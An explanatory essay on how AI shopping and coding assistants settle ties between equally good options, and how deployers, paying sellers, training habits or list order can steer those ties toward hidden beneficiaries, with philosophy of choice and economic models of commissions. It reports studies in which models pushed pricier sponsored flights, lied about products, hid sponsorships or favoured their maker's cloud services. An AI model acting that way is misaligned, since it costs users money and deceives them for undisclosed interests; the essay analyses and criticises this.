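# How an AI's choices between equally good options can serve hidden interests

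## Who an AI assistant chooses for, and what a tie-break is

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a user. Today's assistants run on large language models, which learn to predict how a text continues by training on very large amounts of text. Many tasks require the assistant to choose between options that would serve the user equally well. Whoever controls how it chooses can make it favor their own company, or a business that pays them, in a large share of these cases without any single choice looking wrong.

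Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy a particular model of wireless earbuds. Two shops stock it at the same price and with the same delivery time. Shop A pays the company that runs the assistant a commission on each sale, out of its own margin, and Shop B doesn't. The assistant buys from Shop A. The user receives the right earbuds on the right day, as they would have from Shop B.

### How the assistant comes to pick a shop

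A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each token, it processes all the text so far, including the company's standing instructions (the system prompt, which users normally do not see), the user's request, and the search results that list the two shops. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around the model selects one. The choice between the shops happens when the next token begins a shop's name. Models that write out their reasoning first may choose a shop earlier in the text, but they do so by the same process. Anything that shifts the probabilities of "Shop A" and "Shop B" can therefore determine which shop gets the order.

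Instructions are the most direct influence. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test assistant for booking flights. They used the system prompt to suggest that the model prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission, but left the decision to the model. A similar sentence could be enough to give Shop A the earbuds order. Without changing the model's instructions, the company can also use ordinary software to move Shop A up the list, or drop Shop B from it, before the model receives the results.

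Habits from training can affect a model's choices without any instruction. A model that has read much of the web has absorbed what people think of well-known names, and *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reputation influences which items it selects. Later training can add to the habit or change it. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of items in which one was marked as better. When the better item came more often from a particular website, the models learned to prefer the website itself. If Shop A had the better offer in most of the training examples, a model could keep choosing Shop A even when the two offers are identical. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it or knowing about it.

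The order of the list also matters. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that shopping agents chose quite differently when the same products appeared in a different order on the page, and that the direction of the effect varied by model. In the same study, an update to one Google model switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row, so a shop could suddenly lose sales because of a model update that had nothing to do with shops.

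At the last step, most assistants draw the next token at random, roughly in proportion to the probabilities, so the same request can end at different shops on different occasions. To allow for this randomness when using a model to extract brand names from chatbot answers, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, ran the same prompt five times and took a majority vote. A random draw treats two shops equally only when their probabilities are equal. If the model gives Shop A a probability of 0.7 and Shop B 0.3, about 700 of 1,000 such orders go to Shop A.

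A *tie-break rule* is whatever settles the choice when the user's criteria do not, whether someone wrote it down, the model learned it in training or it arose by accident. Every assistant has one. Examples include taking the first shop on the list, flipping a coin and asking the user. Options are tied when they are exactly equal by the user's criteria, but much the same questions arise for near-ties, where the difference is too small to matter.

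### The parties to the choice

Five kinds of party can influence where the earbuds order goes. The user typically knows about some of them but knows little about what the others are doing.

| Party | Role in the earbuds purchase | Means of influence | What the user typically knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Wants the earbuds | The request and any limits set in it | Their own wishes |
| Deployer | Offers the assistant and collects the commission | System prompt; software that sorts or filters the list | The company's name, but not its instructions or its commissions |
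| Model developer | Built the language model | Training | Perhaps the name, but not the habits the model picked up |
| Paying third party | Shop A | A contract with the deployer | The name on the receipt, but not the payment behind it |
| Outsider | Any seller or publisher that writes web pages to attract the model | Wording of pages and product titles | Usually nothing |

The deployer and the developer may be one company, as when OpenAI offers ChatGPT on its own models, or two, as when a travel site builds its assistant on a model it rents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) groups advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers as parties that shape an agent through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives. The paper distinguishes them from attackers, who take over an agent with malicious text. Those in the first group may be doing nothing illegal,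 and a security filter that looks for attacks will not detect their influence.

The outsider has no contract with anyone and influences the model only through the text it reads. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that changing only an item's title can make a language-model recommender show it more often while the recommender's overall performance stays about the same. This makes the tactic hard for the deployer to notice, since the usual quality measures barely change. Zac and Gal report in the online publication ProMarket that firms are already testing how to make their web content more visible in chatbot recommendations.

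Lawyers and economists call the party an agent acts for the *principal*. In the earbuds case, the principal is the user. Under agency law, a human agent owes the principal loyalty, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes part of that duty as ensuring that all benefits of the agent's actions go to the principal. These terms can be applied to software without assuming it has motives. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) does not assume that a personal assistant has intentions. It treats the assistant as a function from inputs to outputs and tests whether the price of the items it recommends rises with the user's apparent wealth. The same method can be used to test whether commissions affect recommendations.

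A *hidden principal* is a party whose interests steer the choice without anyone telling the user. The company that runs the earbuds assistant is a hidden principal if its commission decides where the order goes, even though the user knows which company runs it. An assistant on Shop A's website that buys only from Shop A, and is open about that, has no hidden principal. An advertiser that buys a labelled slot underneath an answer is not a hidden principal either. OpenAI is testing this format in ChatGPT, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

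An interest steers a choice if changing the interest would change the choice. Suppose Shop B paid the commission instead of Shop A. If orders would then shift towards Shop B, the commission is steering them. If they would stay with Shop A because that name appeared more often in the model's training data, Shop A gets the orders by luck and the deployer happens to profit.

The *favoured option* is the one whose selection benefits the deployer or a third party. Every sale benefits the shop that makes it, so the term is useful only when a party with influence over the choice gains more from one option than from another. Here the favoured option is Shop A, even when the assistant buys from Shop B, because the label depends on who would gain.

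### Favouring among equals, harming and deceiving

An assistant can serve a hidden principal by choosing something worse for the user, by misleading the user about an option, or by favouring one side when the options are equally good. Public discussion of advertising in chatbots tends not to distinguish between these. The subject here is the third, and the easiest way to see it is to change the earbuds example.

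An assistant that buys from Shop A when Shop B charges less has cost the user money. Wu and colleagues tested this with flights and found that 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored ticket more than half the time, even though it was substantially more expensive. Zac and Gal found the same kind of loss among human shoppers, who spent more when a chatbot advised them and got no clear gain in quality.

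If the prices go back to what they were and the assistant falsely tells the user that Shop B has sold out, the user loses nothing on the purchase but comes away with a false belief. Wu and colleagues include several cases of this sort, such as lying about a product, hiding a flaw in the sponsored one, and not disclosing the sponsorship. The last is harder to classify, because an assistant that favours Shop A in a tie without mentioning the commission has made no false statement about either shop. But the user may have assumed that nobody was paying for the choice.

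In the original example, the user gets the best available deal and hears nothing false about it. A user may have no complaint even when these conditions are not met. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a shopping agent whose system prompt favours certain sellers even when others charge less. The user gets an item within the limits they set and sees nothing wrong, but overpaying has still harmed them. Options are tied only if they are equal by the user's criteria, and a user who sees only the chosen option cannot check that.

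A habit that breaks ties can also lead an assistant to pick a worse option, though evidence on how readily this happens is mixed. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that a near-total preference for known brands disappeared once products differed in quality, but the agents that Song and colleagues tested often passed over a better item because of the website it came from.

### Ties outside shopping

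Programmers now leave many decisions to coding agents, assistants that write and run software over many steps. Suppose a programmer asks for a component that passes messages between two parts of an application. Google and Amazon both sell services that do this, and the programmer hasn't said which to use. The agent has to choose one, and the programmer's company pays that provider from then on.

Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave models this task and 19 others for which several providers offer a comparable service. In the messaging example, Amazon's models wrote code for Amazon's service, and every other model wrote code for Google's. Google's models made the same choice as models from companies with no stake, which popularity would explain, so only Amazon's models stand out. Catal and colleagues therefore count only the excess, meaning how much more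 often a model picks its own company's services than unaffiliated models pick them. The largest excess was 18.8 percentage points when models wrote single pieces of code, and 39.2 points when they worked as agents on a set of ten files. An early choice also tended to carry over into later files that did not depend on it, so one tie-break could settle several more. An excess does not show that anyone planned it. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) had already found that for some tasks most of the code from several models relied on one provider.

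Comparable cloud services are seldom identical, so some choices between them are near-ties at best. Citations can come closer to a true tie. For example, a user asks what a central bank decided this morning, and the assistant needs to link to one of three news sites that carry the same agency report. The user learns the same thing from any of them, but the linked site gains a reader and some standing as a source. If one of the three had a commercial agreement with the deployer, it would be the favoured option.

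Khan and colleagues tested almost this situation. They showed models two news stories with the same meaning under the names of different outlets and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently preferred some names to others. Some of this is sensible, because a reader who cannot check a story has reason to go by the outlet's record. If the user can learn something about reliability from that record, the two stories are not tied. The models also preferred a medical journal for medical papers and mostly did not choose it for papers on computer vision. A preference for a name is a tie-break only when the name carries no further information that the user would care about.

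### When the user no longer sees the alternatives

A chatbot that lists both shops lets the user choose between them, and the user may have a loyalty card at Shop B or like it better. An agent that completes the purchase makes that choice itself. Rienecker and colleagues point out that slight differences in model behaviour can then give some businesses a systematic economic advantage, because the model determines which businesses are considered at all.

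Such agents are already on sale. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, pay for things on a user's behalf. It opened to Pro subscribers in the US, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the cheaper Plus plan followed on December 2. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to compare products and decide what to buy. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is not taking a cut of purchases for now, so Wallet does not yet have an equivalent of the commission in the earbuds example.

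For now, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. For the earbuds, those details would be the same at either shop, except for the seller's name if the screen shows it. OpenAI expects to relax the approval requirement. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the company says users will eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits they set beforehand, such as a maximum spend, a product category or a time period. Shop A and Shop B would both fall within any such limits, so the agent would choose between them using its tie-break rule.

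## When two options count as equally good

How often an assistant uses its tie-break rule depends on what counts as equally good. Two options can be treated as equally good for at least four different reasons.

### Four kinds of equality

The earbuds order is the simplest case because the goods are identical and only the seller differs. If the seller matters to the user, perhaps because Shop B accepts returns for longer, the two offers are not identical.

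Options can also differ and still score the same. Suppose a user needs a hotel near a station and tells the assistant that each minute of walking saved is worth one euro. One hotel costs €100 and is ten minutes away, and another costs €105 and is five minutes away. The second hotel costs €5 more but saves five minutes of walking, so by the user's own measure the two are equally good.

Sometimes one option probably is better, but the difference is too small to measure. For example, an assistant asked to find a plumber might find one with an average rating of 4.8 stars and another with 4.7, each from 40 reviews. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about one star, the gap between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.22 stars, so a gap of 0.1 could easily come from who happened to leave a review. With 4,000 reviews each, the standard error would fall to about 0.02, and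 the same gap would be good evidence that the first plumber's customers are happier.

In the last kind, no facts are missing. A user with a fixed budget asks for a week's holiday, and the assistant finds a cabin by a lake and a flat in the middle of Rome. The cabin is quieter and the flat is closer to things to do. The user reads both descriptions carefully and still can't call either one better.

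In the terms used here, the two shops are tied, and so are the two hotels. The plumbers are a near-tie if the assistant's tolerance is at least 0.1 stars. The holidays are harder to classify because philosophers disagree about whether options like these are equal.

### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave the standard account of selecting without a reason in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes their definition in *Picking vs. Choosing*. People choose when their selection among alternatives is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", and they pick when they take one without having a preference among them.

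Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of identical candies. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none, so you have a reason to take a candy but no reason to take any particular one. She adds that picking need not be trivial, because the balance of reasons defines it, whatever the stakes. A saver who takes one of two index funds with the same fees and holdings is picking, even if a whole pension is at stake.

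Something still has to cause the selection. *The Concept of Picking* says the agent then falls back on "a causal process unrelated to reasons". For someone reaching into the bowl, the cause may be which candy is nearest. For an assistant, it may be the order of a list or a random draw between tokens. The paper distinguishes picking from using a formal lottery, such as a coin toss. This distinction is useful for assistants because a fair coin gives every option a known chance, while reaching for the nearest candy does not.

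A person picking for themselves need not consider anyone else's reasons, but when an assistant picks for a user, the deployer may care a great deal which shop gets the order. The purchase is then a pick for the user but a choice for the deployer. The philosopher Ruth Chang makes a related distinction in a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022). If someone offers you a million dollars to settle an unclear comparison one way, you have a reason to settle it that way, but the money doesn't affect how the two things compare. She calls such grounds extrinsic. A commission is also an extrinsic ground, except that the deployer receives the money and the user doesn't know about it.

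### The small-improvement argument

The two holidays may look like another case for picking. Chang argues that they are not equal, using what she calls the small-improvement argument. She gives its fullest early statement in *The possibility of parity* (2002) and a more accessible one in *Hard Choices* (2017), where the options are lemon sorbet and apple pie. Applied to the holidays, with the free use of a rowing boat as the improvement, it has three premises and two conclusions:

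1. The cabin is neither better nor worse than the flat as a holiday for this user.
2. The cabin with a boat is better than the cabin without one.
3. The cabin with a boat is not better than the flat.
4. Therefore the cabin and the flat are not equally good. If they were, anything better than the cabin would also be better than the flat, which contradicts premise 3.
5. Therefore the cabin is not better than the flat, not worse than it and not equal to it.

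Every line has to use the same standard, here "as a holiday for this user". The step to line 4 also relies on what Chang calls the substitutability of equality, the principle that if two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison.

The hotels are different, because the €100 hotel becomes the better option if its price drops by one euro. A small improvement can therefore serve as a rough test for a true tie. If it would settle the choice, the options were equal or very close to it. Otherwise, the choice isn't a true tie.

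Chang explains the case of the cabin and the flat by saying they are *on a par*, which she proposes as a fourth way for two things to compare. She asks whether the difference between two options has a direction and whether it has a size. The difference between sorbet and a saucer of mud has a clear direction. The difference between two identical bowls of sorbet is zero. She argues that the difference between sorbet and pie is real, because the two pleasures are so unlike, but that it favours neither.

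Other philosophers accept the argument but draw a different conclusion. Joseph Raz used a similar case, a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, to argue that some options cannot be compared at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains Chang's reply, which compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. In Chang's example, a line of sculptors runs from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor. One small step up the line shouldn't make a comparison impossible, so he must be comparable to Michelangelo too. Several philosophers have objected to this reasoning, which is open to the usual worries about arguments that proceed by many small steps.

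#### Uncertainty and vagueness

Other critics doubt the premises. The user may prefer one of the holidays without having worked out which. Premises 1 and 3 would then describe the user's uncertainty rather than how the holidays compare. In *Hard Choices*, Chang answers that people are authorities on some questions, such as which dessert tastes better to them right now. Someone who has tasted both and finds neither better isn't missing any information. If the whipped cream on the pie is too slight an improvement to notice, we can add more until it is noticeable. This answer works well for dessert but less well for a holiday the user hasn't been on yet. Most requests to an assistant involve options the user hasn't tried, so uncertainty probably explains a larger share of the hard comparisons an assistant faces than of those philosophers tend to discuss.

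John Broome's explanation, in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, is that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for those in between there is no definite answer, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. Broome's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to decide in wartime France whether to stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French in Britain. Leaving would definitely be better if the journey were easy and he could contribute a lot, and staying would definitely be better if he were very unlikely to arrive. In a range of cases between these, neither is definitely better. If the cabin and the flat fall in such a range, it is indefinite whether the cabin with a boat is better than the flat. Premise 3 is then not definitely true, so the argument cannot rule out that the two holidays are equal or that one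 is better.

Chang replies that people can settle a vague question by decree. Once everyone agrees to call a man with thinning hair bald, there is nothing left to find out. Declaring the cabin better, by contrast, does not settle whether it is better. Defenders of vagueness have attributed this remaining doubt to the anxiety of big decisions, but Chang finds it in small ones too. If a teacher decrees that one child's finger painting is more beautiful than another child's very different one, that does not settle which is more beautiful.

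An assistant doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the practical problem is much the same on each view. The user's stated criteria don't identify a better option, and a small improvement to one option doesn't change that. This gives a hidden principal more room to influence the choice than an exact tie would. If Shop A raises its price by a dollar, the tie is broken and Shop B has the better offer. But the owner of the cabin could take away the boat, and perhaps the firewood too, and the user still couldn't say the flat was better.

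The views differ more on what the user loses when the assistant decides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang holds that when two options are on a par, a person can create a reason to choose one by committing to it. If she is right, an assistant that books the cabin without asking has made a decision that belonged to the user. If the user is only uncertain, asking might still bring out a preference. Neither concern applies to identical earbuds, so asking about them would mostly waste the user's time.

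### Scores and tolerances

Ranking software usually handles all of these cases by giving each option a number. Write sᵢ for the score of option i and s* for the best score available. For a tolerance d, the tied set is

T(d) = { i : s* − sᵢ ≤ d }

An option is in the tied set if its score is within d of the best score. The set includes only exact ties when d = 0, and also near-ties when d is larger.

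Suppose an assistant scores five models of earbuds, P to T, out of ten. P gets 9.0, Q 8.9, R 8.8, S 8.5 and T 7.0.

| Tolerance d | Tied set | Most the user can lose, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | 0 |
| 0.15 | P, Q | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | P, Q, R | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | P, Q, R, S | 0.5 |

At a tolerance of d = 0, there is no tie and the assistant buys P. At d = 0.6, four of the five models count as equal, and the tie-break rule determines which one the user gets. The fifth, T, counts as equal only if d is at least 2.0. If S is the favoured option, the assistant can choose it only if d is at least 0.5. Under this definition, the user never loses more than d points on a single choice, but the monetary value of a point depends on how the assistant built the scores.

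One good reason to have some tolerance is measurement error. In the plumbers example, a rule that always took the higher rating would often be following noise. Another reason is that people don't notice very small differences. Psychologists call the smallest change a person can detect the *just-noticeable difference*, and Weber's law, from 1834, suggests that it grows in proportion to the starting level. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* points out that the standard economic model of choice in effect sets this threshold to zero. If something like Weber's law holds for prices, a sensible tolerance would be a percentage, because two dollars is a lot on a phone cable and very little on a laptop. But a difference can matter even if people don't notice it. A user may never notice that a fridge uses slightly more electricity and will still pay for it every month.

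A language model may read five product pages and name one without scoring them or stating a tolerance. It can still behave as if it had a tolerance, by letting a brand name or a product's position on the list outweigh small differences in quality.

### Chains of small differences

If P equals Q and Q equals R, then P equals R, but near-equality does not always carry over this way. At a tolerance of 0.15, P and Q count as equal, and so do Q and R, but P and R do not because they are 0.2 apart.

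In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of preference around the fact that differences too small to notice can add up to one that matters. His example was a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. In a row of 401 cups, the first has one cube and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so has no preference between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last, which has five cubes.

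An assistant can go wrong in the same way if it compares options two at a time. Suppose the tolerance is 0.3 and the assistant works down the list, switching to the next model whenever it is within tolerance of the current pick and pays a higher commission. If the commissions rise from P to S, the assistant moves from P to Q, then to R, then to S, which is exactly 0.3 below R. It ends up 0.5 below the best option, although the tolerance was supposed to limit the loss to 0.3. The definition above prevents this because it compares every option with the best one, not with its neighbour.

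The same drift can happen over time. An agent renews a user's phone contract every year, and each year it switches to one that scores 0.1 lower, within a tolerance of 0.15. After ten years the user has a contract one point worse than the original, even if the original was available every year. Chang describes a version of this for hard comparisons and calls it *normative leakage*. Someone can't rank a job in banking against one in interior design, and chooses design. They are then offered the same banking job without its year-end bonus, can't rank that against design either, and take it. Each decision seemed permissible, but they now have a worse job than the one they turned down.

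For the phone contract, the agent can compare each renewal with the best contract on the market as well as the user's current one. Broome's answer to the career case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, is that someone who picks law over music has also picked law over any worse career in music. They may change their mind later, but only by disowning the earlier decision. An agent could apply this by recording the offers it has declined and refusing anything worse than one of them, unless the user's wishes have changed.

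### Who decides how many ties there are

So far the five scores have been fixed, but in practice someone, usually the deployer, decides which criteria to count, how much weight to give each and how finely to score. Each decision changes how often the tie-break rule applies.

The choice of criteria has the largest effect on whether two options count as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one act that promotes equality and another that promotes liberty. The two may be impossible to rank overall but easy to rank on liberty alone. Removing a criterion can also make a clear difference disappear. If the assistant only checks that the earbuds cost less than $100 and arrive by Friday, every model that passes is tied, including T. Spending limits like those OpenAI plans for ChatGPT Wallet would have this effect if the agent treated them as the user's only criteria.

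Rounding has a similar effect. If the assistant rounds to the nearest half point, P, Q and R all score 9.0 and tie. If it rounds to whole numbers, S, with 8.5, may join them, depending on how the software treats an exact half. Under the rule most people learn at school, 8.5 becomes 9. The built-in rounding function in Python, a widely used programming language, rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, so 8.5 becomes 8 and S is not part of the tie.

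Rounding is also less predictable than a tolerance. Scores of 8.51 and 9.49 both round to 9 although they are almost a full point apart, while 8.49 and 8.51 round to 8 and 9. Letter grades have the same problem. As *Hard Choices* notes, two papers with a B may still differ in quality.

To see the effect of the weights, suppose each total combines a score for sound and a score for price, with cheaper models scoring higher on price. The totals in the fourth column use a weight of 0.5 for each score and match the earlier totals. Those in the last column use 0.4 for sound and 0.6 for price.

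| Model | Sound | Price | Total, sound at 0.5 | Total, sound at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 8 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Q | 9.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| R | 9.3 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| S | 7 | 10 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| T | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

With equal weights, P is the only winner at d = 0, and S is in fourth place, half a point behind P. If the weight on sound is 0.4 instead, P scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8 and S scores 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.8. Changing only the weights makes the two earbuds tie exactly, without any tolerance or rounding.

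The table also shows that a tolerance can make two options count as equal even when one is better on every criterion. P beats Q on both sound and price, so it stays 0.1 ahead whatever the weights are, and no user who cares about sound and price would prefer Q. At a tolerance of 0.15, the assistant still treats the two as equal. A deployer could avoid this by removing any option that another beats on every criterion before checking for ties, provided the differences are large enough to measure.

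If the deployer earns a commission on S, it could lower the weight on sound to 0.35, and S would win outright with 8.95 against 8.7 for P. But it doesn't need to, because at 0.4 the two models tie and the tie-break rule can send every order to S. The deployer can then truthfully tell users that no model scored higher. Many buyers care more about price than about sound, so a weight of 0.4 is easy to defend, and nobody can tell from the number alone why the deployer chose it.

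## What favouring one side in ties gains, and what it costs the user

The value of a tie-break rule depends on how many choices it settles. Suppose an assistant makes N choices, and in a share t of them the favoured option is in the tied set, which has m members. An even-handed rule would pick the favoured option in 1/m of those cases. If the actual rule picks it with probability b, the number of choices shifted towards it is

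N × t × (b − 1/m)

Suppose an AI places a million orders for earbuds, and the only two sellers, Shop A and Shop B, tie or nearly tie in 30% of them. Always picking Shop A in those cases gives it 1,000,000 × 0.3 × (1 − 1/2) = 150,000 more sales than an even split would. If Shop A pays the deployer €5 in commission on each sale, the deployer earns an extra €750,000.

The result changes with the size of the tied set and the strength of the rule. These figures keep N at a million and t at 0.3:

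| Options in the tied set (m) | Chance of picking the favoured option (b) | Choices shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 150,000 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 240,000 |
| 5 | 0 | −60,000 |

Favouring one option gains more when more options are tied, because an even-handed rule would have chosen that option less often. If the number of tied options, m, varies between choices, the formula should use the average of 1/m. Using the average of m instead would overstate the gain.

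The formula measures the shift away from an even split, and the commission may not have caused all of it. If a model would pick Shop A in 70% of ties without the commission, a rule that raises this to 100% adds only 90,000 sales. The other 60,000 sales above an even split come from the model's training.

### The user's loss when offers stay the same

The user loses nothing when two offers are exactly tied, but the assistant may pick the slightly worse offer when they are nearly tied. The natural way to measure that loss is to compare the assistant with one that always picks the better offer.

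Suppose the tolerance is €0.50 and the gap between the shops is equally likely to lie anywhere from €0.50 in Shop A's favour to €0.50 in Shop B's. An assistant that always picks Shop A picks the better offer half the time. In the other half, the user loses €0.25 on average, so the average loss per near-tie is €0.125. Over 300,000 near-ties, users lose €37,500.

A coin toss costs users the same, because it picks the worse shop half the time and the average gap is again €0.25. On these assumptions, the deployer collects its €750,000 while users do no worse than they would under a random rule.

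Always picking Shop A costs the same as tossing a coin only if the gaps are spread evenly between the two shops. A shop that pays commission may charge more to cover it, which would tend to make its offers worse. If Shop A were never better, and the gaps ran evenly from zero to €0.50 against it, always picking it would cost €75,000, while a coin toss would cost €37,500. No rule could have avoided the loss if the assistant had no way to know which offer was better, as with the two plumbers, whose ratings differed only by noise.

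### How a favoured seller can use up the tolerance

So far the shops' offers have been fixed, but Shop A sets its own price. Suppose Shop B sells the earbuds for €50 and Shop A would make €10 on each sale at that price, after commission. If the assistant always bought from the cheaper shop, Shop A would lose the order by charging a cent more than Shop B. With a €0.50 tolerance and a tie-break in its favour, it keeps the order at any price up to €50.50 and loses it above that. Every extra cent up to that limit is profit, so Shop A's best price is €50.50.

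If the AI does this in every near-tie, users overpay by €0.50 on each of 300,000 orders. They lose €150,000 in total, four times the earlier loss.

Breaking ties with a coin toss gives Shop A much less reason to raise its price. At €50.50 it would win only half of the near-ties, whereas at €49.49 it would be cheap enough to fall outside the tolerance and win every order. On 1,000 orders, the higher price would earn it 500 × €10.50 = €5,250 and the lower one 1,000 × €9.49 = €9,490. Raising the price would earn more than cutting it only if Shop A's profit per sale at €50 were below about €1.50. When the tie-break favours Shop A, it earns €10,500 at the higher price, so it has no reason to cut.

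The €150,000 figure assumes that Shop A can see Shop B's price and adjust to it each time, that Shop B does not respond, and that the number of near-ties stays at 300,000. Shop A doesn't need to be told about the rule, though, because it can raise its price by a few cents and watch whether orders fall. It could also ship more slowly or shorten its returns period, as long as the score drops by no more than the tolerance.

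Whether a favoured seller worsens its offer depends on how it competes. In *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) analyse an intermediary that owns one of two sellers and sends it more customers than the quality of its match justifies. With more customers, the favoured seller gains more from raising its profit per customer. When sellers compete on price, as in the earbuds example, it does this by charging more, and bias always harms consumers. With free websites funded by advertising, bias can instead improve the offer. Better content may raise both the visitor's benefit and the advertising revenue, and since its cost is largely fixed, a site with more visitors has more reason to invest in it. Consumers can then gain from the bias on balance, even though some are sent to the wrong site.

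Commissions can raise prices too. *Intermediation and Steering* (Teh and Wright, 2022) models an intermediary that considers both sellers' prices and the commissions they offer when choosing which seller to recommend. In the model, this steering raises commissions and consumer prices, and prices rise as more sellers compete, though competition usually lowers them.

### The incentive to widen the tolerance

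The deployer earns extra only from choices within the tolerance, so it gains by widening the tolerance. If gaps between €0.50 and €1.00 are as common as smaller ones, doubling the tolerance to €1.00 doubles the number of choices within it.

| Tolerance | Near-ties | Extra commission | Users' loss, offers unchanged | Users' loss, Shop A at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.50 | 300,000 | €750,000 | €37,500 | €150,000 |
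| €1.00 | 600,000 | €1,500,000 | €150,000 | €600,000 |

The deployer's gain doubles and the users' loss quadruples, because there are twice as many near-ties and the average loss in each is twice as large.

What stops the deployer from going further is whatever it loses by serving users badly. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, build this into a model of an adviser who recommends one of two products. The adviser knows the probability q that product A suits the customer better. Selling A earns a commission f_A, selling B earns f_B, and the adviser gets an additional benefit w if the customer ends up with the more suitable product. Recommending A is then worth f_A + qw, and recommending B is worth f_B + (1 − q)w. The adviser recommends A whenever q is at least

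q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2w

With equal commissions, the cutoff is one half, and the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to be the better match. If A pays €5 more than B, the cutoff falls to 0.45 when w is €50 and to 0.25 when w is €10. At 0.25, the adviser recommends A even when B is three times as likely to be the better match.

In the model, w can come from fines for unsuitable sales, fear of losing future business or professional concern for the customer. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* mentions word of mouth and repeat business as influences on real brokers. These pressures are likely to be weak in near-ties. A customer who paid 50 cents too much for the right earbuds can't complain that they were unsuitable and will probably come back.

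Competition can also remove the bias. If Shop B matches the €5 commission, the deployer no longer gains by preferring Shop A. Inderst and Ottaviani find that two equally cost-efficient firms pay equal commissions, so the advice is balanced no matter how little the adviser cares about suitability. When costs differ, the more efficient firm can afford higher commissions and wins more recommendations.

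#### Losses too small to notice

Suppose an assistant makes 200 purchases a year for a user and treats 60 of them as ties because the offers are within €0.50 of each other. Always picking the favoured shop in those ties costs the user €7.50 a year if offers stay the same, and €30 if the shop adjusts its offers to be the full €0.50 worse each time. Across ten million such users, that is €75 million or €300 million a year.

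No single receipt shows a loss of more than 50 cents, so checking one isn't worth a user's time. The deployer sees the total, and it can also test different tolerances on large groups of users to measure the effect on its commissions. No individual user can run such a test.

### Rivals and new firms

In an exact tie, the favoured shop and the deployer gain only what the rival shop loses. Suppose each shop makes €10 on a sale before commission, and Shop A pays its €5 commission whether or not the rule favours it. Moving 150,000 tied orders from Shop B to Shop A costs Shop B €1.5 million in profit. Half of this goes to Shop A and half to the deployer. Users are unaffected, so they have no reason to object on Shop B's behalf.

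Losing sales also weakens a rival's reasons to improve. If the shops otherwise split the orders evenly, Shop B sells 500,000 pairs when a coin toss settles ties and 350,000 when the rule favours Shop A. A better warehouse system that costs €1 million therefore adds €2 per sale in the first case and about €2.86 in the second. Small improvements may win Shop B no orders, because the assistant switches only when Shop B beats Shop A by more than the tolerance.

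A new shop faces the same handicap but has no existing sales to fall back on. If it matches Shop A on every criterion, it gets half of the tied orders from the first day under a coin toss, but none under a rule that favours Shop A. Its owner may then decide that opening isn't worth the cost.

Public procurement rules that favour one group of sellers within a stated margin can matter a good deal to sellers while costing the buyer little. California gives small firms a 5% advantage when they bid for state-funded highway work. If the lowest bid from a large firm is $1,000,000, a small firm can win with anything below $1,050,000, and the state pays the small firm's full bid. In *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions*, Krasnokutskaya and Seim (2011) studied 697 projects from 2002 to 2005. The preference changed the winner in only 5% of them, and they estimate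 that it changed the state's costs by no more than 1.5%. Yet for typical projects it moved 5% to 12% of profits from large firms to small ones.

Their study also shows that assuming the same sellers will keep bidding can understate the cost of a preference. Preparing a bid costs money, so a firm stays away if its chance of winning is too low. For one common type of project, they first assumed that the same firms would keep bidding. Giving small firms a quarter of the spending then required a preference of over 50%, which raised the calculated cost by 0.23%. Once they allowed large firms to drop out, the same preference raised costs by 7.8%.

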